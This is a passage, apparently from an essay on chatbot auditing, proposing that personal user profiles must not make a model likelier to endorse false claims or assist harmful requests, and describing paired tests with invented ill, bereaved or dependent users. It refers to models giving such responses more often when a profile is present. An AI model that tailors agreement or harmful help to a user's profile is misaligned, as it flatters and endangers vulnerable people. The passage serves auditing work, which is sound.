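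A clearer rule would be that personal information must not make a model more likely to endorse a false claim or help with a harmful request. Auditors could check this by sending the same messages with and without a profile, as Guo and Bhattacharjee and their colleagues did, and by including many invented users who are ill, bereaved or dependent on the chatbot. They would need no real person's data, and a model would fail if it gave such responses more often with the profile than without it. Auditors would still miss some harmful combinations of traits. To find those, they would have to look at real profiles, which contain the information that users have most reason to keep private.
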